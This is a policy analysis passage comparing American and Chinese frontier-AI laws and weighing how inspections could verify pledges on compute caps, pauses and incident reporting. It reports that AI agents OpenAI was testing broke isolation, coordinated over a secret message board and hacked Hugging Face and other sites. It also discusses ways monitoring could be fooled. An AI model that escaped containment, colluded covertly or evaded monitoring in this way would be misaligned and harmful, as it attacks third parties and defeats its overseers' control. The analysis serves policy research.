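California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Illinois was the third, in July 2026, and all three laws follow the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

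New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other two compare as follows, according to the copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI rules, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
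| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | Every year, with a redacted version online |
| Public access to incident reports | None | None |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | By January 2029 |
| Top penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

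Both laws cover models that a company uses only internally, which China's chatbot rules exempt. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. Foreigners won't see these summaries, though, because California's lawmakers took the assessments out of the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. They also cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

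The bigger problem for a restraint pledge is that the laws define incidents too narrowly. A company must report the theft of its model's weights, or a loss of control, only if someone is killed or injured. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and any model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk. Neither law requires companies to report how many chips they have or how much compute a training run used, so a lab could break a compute cap without having anything to report.

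As written, the laws apply to any developer, foreign or domestic, whose models people in these states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the compute threshold may exclude most Chinese labs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about a seventh of the compute needed to meet it.

California protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois also sets up confidential channels for employees' reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the Illinois act defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which probably excludes technicians who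 keep the computing cluster running. California removed contractors from its bill's protections before passing it.

An American engineer who told a newspaper that her lab was still training during a pause would therefore have to rely on other laws for protection. Her employer could fire her and perhaps sue her, but it couldn't take her passport, and she could easily find a reporter.

### How the Hugging Face attack came out

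The best test of American openness so far is an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports. METR, which tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

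Outsiders had a detailed account within seven weeks, although no federal law required OpenAI to publish one. California's law may not have required a report either. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and a billion dollars of damage seems unlikely. The agents' secret message board might fall under the remaining clause, on models that deceive their developer, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it didn't.

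The victim of the attack also had its own reasons to speak up. If a lab kept training on its own servers during a pause, there would be no such victim, and foreigners would have to wait for an employee or a supplier to talk. American openness is therefore much better at exposing accidents than secret violations, though a large company would struggle to keep hundreds of employees quiet for long.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it's unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. Even if the company confessed fully, Beijing might not believe that the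 American government was not involved.

### Can Washington make a lab stop?

Policy researchers Lee and Hedlin write in their October 2026 article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Joe Biden imposed something close to such a duty in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. Presidents can evidently both impose and remove reporting duties quickly.

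The main federal arrangement is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

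In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to check whether the companies meet their commitments. But Lee and Hedlin note that the accord doesn't require reports to regulators, so an auditor who found a serious problem would tell the company's board, and the government might never hear of it.

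The US government also has little capacity to test models. A June 2026 order created a voluntary system for officials to examine powerful models before release, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models last year, so CAISI could spend about $250,000 on each if it spent its whole budget on testing them.

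The US government has some power over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several of them and can compel executives to testify. The Commerce Department took only days to introduce its new rule on renting chips abroad. Presidents can also pressure companies informally. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after a scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. This somewhat resembles Chinese practice, but the American press reported the pressure almost immediately.

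A company can, however, challenge an American order in court. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Washington agreed to a pause, it would need a new law or a bold reading of an old one to enforce it. The labs could sue and keep training unless a judge let the order take effect in the meantime.

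Congress may change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

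### What the American state hides

American transparency rules mostly don't cover the government's own work. California and Illinois both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a lab would probably not have to mention a hacking model it had built for the NSA. Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security, and federal agencies can refuse requests for classified records.

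The United States has also done secret work that may have violated a treaty. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The United States had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The government considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but some officials had worried that the bomb broke the treaty. The experiments were over before the article appeared, so other countries had no chance to object.

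The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade. Newspapers reported part of this in 2006, but the public got documentary proof only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, leaked it. He left the country before the documents were published, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act.

Still, both secrets came out, and Americans have more ways to expose their government than Chinese citizens do. Congressional committees receive classified briefings, and members sometimes embarrass a president of their own party. In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records on chip exports. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. Almost everything foreigners know about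 Beijing's side of this trade comes from unnamed sources.

Neither government has shown much interest in outside rules for its armed forces. Wang notes that both declined to join a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain in early 2026.

### What do Chinese labs reveal?

Beijing has far more legal and informal power over its labs than Washington does, but it may lack the expertise to use that power well. Lee and Hedlin note that several agencies share supervision of AI and that China has no central testing body like CAISSI. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's strongest models or inspect its internal records. For now, the government has sent officials from the CAC and NDRC to the labs to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. These visits may well work, but foreigners can't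 tell what the officials asked for or what the labs promised.

Few people outside the government could fill that gap. Chinese business reporters followed DeepSeek's shareholders closely this year, but a reporter who investigated a state laboratory would risk prosecution under the secrecy laws. China's courts answer to the Party, so nobody could sue to make a ministry disclose a training run.

Chinese labs are nonetheless unusually open about their finished models. When they publish a model's weights, anyone can test it for dangerous abilities without asking the company. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders have to test them through the companies' own services.

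Technical papers add details that outsiders can partly check. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters, or individual weights, of which the model uses about 37 billion for each token. It also gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter per token, which comes to:

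6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is a third of the EU's threshold. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 2.788 million chip-hours at full speed would give about 10²⁵ calculations. The paper's figures imply that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed, which is normal for a large training run, so the figures are consistent.

But a consistent paper isn't proof, because outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but must rely on DeepSeek's own figures for tokens and chip-hours. The paper's cost estimate also leaves out earlier research and experiments. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work. A country that had promised to limit all training would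 have to account for such preliminary work too.

Open models also provide little evidence about unreleased ones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Analysts can make such comparisons because the labs release their models. If the state had a stronger model that it never released, the estimate would be wrong, and the published weights would not reveal the error.

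Safety measures could make Chinese labs less transparent. Zhipu and Concordia AI have proposed sorting models into green, yellow and red zones, which Lee and Hedlin see as a possible template. Labs would publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or keep the weights on their own servers, and hold back red ones for review. That would be sensible, but foreigners would lose their best way to examine the models that worry them most.

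Both systems fall short on incident reporting. Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in neither country currently supply the information that the September channel would need. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was unclear whether the channel was working at all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. That would suit Washington better than Beijing, because American incidents are more likely to be public already.

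### Which country would hide more breaches?

A small model helps to show which of these differences matter most. Take one pledge over one year and define four chances:

- *f*: at least one company breaks the pledge on its own
- *s*: the state breaks it, in a year when no company has
- *d1*: foreigners detect the company's breach
- *d2*: foreigners detect the state's breach

The chance of an undetected breach is then:

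*f*(1 − *d1*) + (1 − *f*)*s*(1 − *d2*)

The first part covers a company that cheats without anyone abroad noticing, and the second covers a year in which the companies comply but the state cheats, also undetected abroad.

The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured these chances, and the two countries are caricatures of an open society and a controlled one.

| | *f* | *d1* | *s* | *d2* | Undetected company breach | Undetected state breach | Total |
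|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| Controlled country | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.133 | 0.163 |

The open country's 0.30 doesn't require reckless companies. If it had six labs, each would need only about a 6% chance of cheating.

On these numbers, the controlled country breaks its pledge in 24% of years and the open country in 33.5%. But about two-thirds of the controlled country's breaches go unnoticed, compared with a little over a fifth of the open country's. A foreign government would prefer the controlled country if it cared only about how often the pledge was broken, and the open one if it feared being cheated without knowing it.

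Better control over companies can't bring the controlled country's risk down to the open country's. If its companies never cheated, its total risk of undetected cheating would still be 0.14, because nearly all of that risk comes from the state. To match the open country, its chance of state cheating would have to fall from 0.20 to about 0.066, or foreigners would have to detect about 77% of its state breaches instead of 30%.

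The result is sensitive to the other inputs too:

| Change | Open country | Controlled country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.163 |
| Foreigners detect only half of the open country's company breaches | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| The two states are equally likely to cheat (*s* = 0.20) | 0.116 | 0.163 |
| The two states are equally likely to cheat and equally hard to catch (*s* = 0.20, *d2* = 0.3) | 0.158 | 0.163 |
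| The controlled state is half as likely to cheat (*s* = 0.10) | 0.074 | 0.097 |

The open country's advantage disappears if its companies can hide half of their breaches. That is plausible for a compute cap, since neither the California nor the Illinois law requires labs to report their compute. The advantage also nearly disappears if the open country's government is as willing and able to cheat as the controlled country's. Someone who thinks the NSA would behave much like its Chinese counterpart has little reason to accept the starting numbers.

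The model leaves out how much harm a breach does. A start-up that skips a safety test is a smaller problem than a ministry that secretly trains a model on 100,000 accelerators. If an undetected state breach did three times as much damage as a company's, the open country's score would rise to about 0.10 and the controlled country's to about 0.43.

It also treats detection as a single event, although a breach that comes to light after two years may already have achieved its purpose. It leaves out cases where a state tolerates a company's cheating, or where an intelligence agency discovers a breach but won't reveal how it knows. It assumes that each country's chances stay the same whatever the other does. If Washington believed that the Chinese state would cheat one year in five, some officials would want a secret American project as insurance, and the open country's *s* would rise above 0.05.

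## Could agreed inspections make Party control an advantage?

The model above suggests that foreigners could trust a controlled country about as much as an open one if they caught most breaches by the state. Satellites and leaks are unlikely to catch that many, but inspections that Beijing had agreed to might. The government could arrange them quickly because it can order any company to admit inspectors. Party control would help where inspectors can count or measure something themselves, but hurt where they depend on what Chinese employees tell them or on guards, software and records that the Chinese state controls.

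### What would inspectors need to find out?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors say inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country claims it is. Inspectors also have to confirm that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing, either in a hidden building or on spare chips in a known one. The researchers assume that the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the customer may all be colluding on their government's orders, as they could be in a state-directed breach in China.

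| Method | How soon it could be ready | What Beijing would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under a year | Order every owner to list its chips |
| Inspectors counting chips on site | Under a year | Admit foreigners, including to state data centres |
| Joint checks at data-centre exits | Under two years | Let foreigners see everything that goes in or out |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years | Accept chips that answer signals from foreign servers |
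| Devices that monitor chips from outside | A few months to two years for a first version | Allow foreign-approved equipment into server halls |
| Re-running samples of declared work | No firm date | Make labs store code and data, and hand over samples |
| Private interviews with staff | Now | Let employees speak freely and protect them afterwards |

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI estimated most of these times in late 2024 for *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that both governments badly wanted the agreement to work. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work.

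### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Each factory would record the chips it produced in a register, and each new owner would update it with the chips' location. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, check a sample of chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there.

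Beijing could set up its side of an inspection agreement quickly. Platforms like Xiamen's already collect the identity number of every accelerator, and officials could require the same nationwide. Neither Alibaba nor a city government trying to protect a local data centre could easily refuse.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 accelerators and has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random by identity number and ask to see them, the chance that all 100 are there is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the site had moved only 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. But they have to choose the numbers themselves and read them off the hardware, because a host that controls the computers can make a missing chip appear on a screen.

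*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Video could fill some of the gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as less established than a visit, but less invasive once the cameras are in place. The cameras would have to send their footage to the inspectors or store it in sealed boxes, because if Chinese guards kept the recordings, the inspectors would have to trust the people they were checking.

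A register also doesn't help with chips that are never listed in it. Chinese companies hold hundreds of thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, and listing them would help American prosecutors find the suppliers. Beijing could order the companies to list them anyway, but Washington might first have to promise not to use the list in court. Chinese-made chips are a harder problem, because the state opening its factories to inspection would also have the strongest motive to make an unrecorded batch. Foreign inspectors would need to be at the factory gate from the start.

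### Watching what the chips do

Even with a perfect chip count, inspectors wouldn't catch a ministry that rented 5,000 declared cards in Zhengzhou for three weeks. They would need evidence of what the chips were computing.

One approach is to build monitoring into the chip, which would sign a record of each job with a secret digital key. This would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but Party control makes it much weaker. A state centre would probably use Huawei's chips, and a government that can give Huawei orders could ask for a version that signs false records. Beijing has a similar worry about American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. People can also break security features without a government's help. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of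 Intel's security chips with a laptop, and they estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this, because both governments could design them together and take a random sample apart. Several versions exist on paper:

- **Network monitors.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a box on the line between a data centre and the outside world. It would store a fingerprint of all the traffic, a short code computed from the data that doesn't reveal the data. The host would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. The design is still a schematic, and it works only if inspectors are sure there is no second line.
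- **Power meters.** If the declared jobs account for less electricity than the chips used, something is missing from the declaration. These measurements are imprecise, though. An error of 5% at a site with 100,000 chips would be enough to hide the 5,000 rented cards.
- **Small groups.** Inspectors could check that the host had wired the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they couldn't share the huge amounts of data that a large training run needs.

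Wiring chips into small groups looks most useful in the near term because inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone would need about seven and a half years to reach 10²⁵ calculations. If the agreement set the limit at 10²⁴, one group could break it in nine months. The restriction would also slow legitimate services that handle images and video, and it would weaken as engineers learned to train models over slower links. Beijing's power to order every operator in the country to rewire would help greatly, but local technicians could undo the wiring after the inspectors left, so this method needs cameras too.

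Of the possible checks, re-running parts of a lab's training depends least on the host's honesty. The lab would keep detailed logs of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen slices on their own machines and compare the results. Officials could order a Chinese company to keep such logs for years. They could also order it to forge them, but the forged logs would have to match the results inspectors got when they repeated the work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheats might still manage this, so they suggest further tests to catch results that nobody actually computed.

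Inspectors need a lab's code, data and model weights, which are its most valuable secrets. To protect them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The centre would check this material and report only whether the lab had followed the rules. Nobody has built one, and each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the machines.

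Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install outside devices in as little as several months, but they conclude that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today and that making them verifiable would take about five years of serious effort. Spending so far falls short of a serious effort, with funders giving $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading type of device, enough to buy about 130 H100s.

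### Would anyone speak to the inspectors?

Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues have worked out how to run them in a country that watches its citizens' phones and computers. Employees would visit a building that the foreign inspectors had secured. The host country would have to send everyone relevant at regular intervals, for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not reveal who had talked. Inside, an engineer could read the lab's declarations about her own work, on a screen that neither side's officials could see, and tell the inspectors if any were false. The researchers also suggest rewards and asylum for people who expose a breach.

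Party control would ensure that every engineer on the inspectors' interview list showed up, but some would have rehearsed their answers, and Party members would have sworn to guard the Party's secrets. An offer of asylum would do little to persuade engineers to speak freely if their spouses and children needed permission to leave the country. Truthful answers could also be a crime under the State Secrets Law unless Beijing had first released the information.

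Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden project. If each has a 1% chance of telling inspectors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure drops to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that people decide independently, and one well-publicised arrest would frighten all of them at once.

Beijing could improve the odds by guaranteeing that people on the interview list and their families could keep their passports and travel. Foreign embassies could check whether it kept that promise. The guarantee would require Beijing to reverse this year's travel restrictions for the engineers it most wants to keep. Interviewers from third countries might also help, since an engineer could talk to them without dealing directly with the American government.

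Harack and colleagues think checks that rely on staff are quick to set up but too unreliable to be the only way of verifying an agreement. These checks could become less useful everywhere as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a lab is doing.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, depends on governments to help inspect themselves. Each member must name a national authority that collects declarations from chemical companies and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends the inspectors. China's authority is part of MIIT, the ministry that is now registering computing centres. China issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, before the treaty took effect, and has since received hundreds of inspections. Plant managers cannot realistically refuse foreign inspectors,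 so in this case the government's control makes the treaty work better.

The treaty also lets any member that suspects another government of cheating demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that government's territory. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it has to let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.

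Those four and a half days are a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Nerve agents can leave traces in soil and on equipment for a long time. A training run can stop in a minute, and a technician can copy the finished model onto a few drives and wipe the rest. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors much faster access, or use sealed devices that were already recording before anyone became suspicious.

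Less encouragingly, no member had used a challenge inspection by 2025, more than 25 years after the treaty began. A government that demands one and finds nothing looks foolish and can expect a similar demand in return.

Russia shows that a government can help inspectors and still be suspected of cheating. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, which inspectors could not have overseen without Russian help. Less than six months later, someone used a Russian-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The inspectors had done their job on the declared weapons, but a few grams of undeclared poison were enough for an attack.

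Hidden AI chips would be easier to find than a few grams of poison, but a finished model would not be. Harack and colleagues point out that negotiators took decades to agree on how to check for chemical weapons, and governments would not sign the treaty until that was settled.

### What would Beijing and Washington object to?

Neither government has publicly explained what AI inspections it would accept, so their likely objections have to be inferred from the proposals and older disputes.

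Beijing has a good precedent to cite if it objects that inspectors could spy. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A monitoring device in a server hall would be an even better place to hide a microphone or a way into the network. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple devices with public designs, checking them on arrival and keeping them off the internet. Host officials would also accompany inspectors everywhere, as they do in nuclear inspections. But these escorts could also stop an employee from passing an inspector a note, so private interviews would need separate rules.

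**Trade secrets.** American labs already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models and are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors near their code. Chinese labs might worry that Washington would use an inspection to find out which of their chips were smuggled. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments check the rules without exposing company or state secrets. That may be right, but the tools that best protect privacy are also the furthest from ready. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, which they admit risks leaking sensitive information.

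Both armies will want exemptions for their data centres, but exempting every military data centre would leave the most worrying Chinese project uninspected. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from secret weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing anything else. They also raise the possibility of monitored data centres in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. That idea needs more research, and a government would have to trust that the monitoring device inside didn't reveal the container's location.

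If inspections were reciprocal, Chinese officials could open Alibaba's data centres within days, while an American company could demand a warrant or go to court. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a year and a half after the treaty took effect, let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. China could fairly ask for the same exceptions, and they would be more useful for cheating there because no Chinese court or legislature would question how the leadership used them. The United States would also have more to open to inspection, since Google alone has more computing power than China officially reports.

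### Which pledges could be checked?

| Pledge | Now | After years of engineering | Probably never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Whether a public model has passed agreed tests | Whether the lab tested the same model it put into service, without exposing the weights | Tests of a state model kept at a hidden site |
| Cap on training compute | How many chips are at declared sites | How much compute each training run used | A run small enough for a hidden cluster |
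| Pause | Whether the host has switched chips off | Whether chips that serve customers are also training models | Small experiments and ideas that improve later models |
| Incident reporting | Whether an alert arrives | Perhaps some emergencies, through monitoring in data centres | An accident that officials keep quiet about |

Only pre-release testing could be checked reasonably well now, and only for models that reach the public. Foreign testers can repeat the tests on any model with open weights. For closed models, the two governments could witness each other's tests, but they would still need a way to prove that the company hadn't swapped the model afterwards. Party control would help Beijing make companies submit to the testing.

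A cap and a pause would both need years of engineering. Baker and colleagues note that negotiators could make a cap easier to verify by limiting how many chips a country owns instead of how it uses them. Inspectors would then need only a declaration and a search for hidden clusters, and Beijing could help with both by registering its chips. But a country could stay under the limit and still train a very powerful model by running its chips longer.

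A government could prove today that it had paused AI development by switching off its AI chips and letting inspectors watch them, but it would lose its chatbots and everything else that runs on those chips. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would keep existing AI services running. It bans training above 10²⁴ calculations, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and keeps any group of more than 16 H100 chips inside a monitored site. Because better methods could still make models stronger within those limits, it also restricts research and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement. Party control would make it easy for Beijing to announce a ban on such research, but very hard for foreigners to find out whether a state institute was obeying it.

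Inspectors can't tell from incident reports alone whether a lab had no incidents or failed to report them, which is the most important thing to check. They might learn of an unreported incident from an employee or the lab's logs, but a near miss may leave no record that anyone outside the lab would know to ask for. Harack and colleagues answer "maybe" to whether five years of work would make an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies verifiable. The September channel isn't yet developed enough for such checks to be useful. In mid-November the two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).
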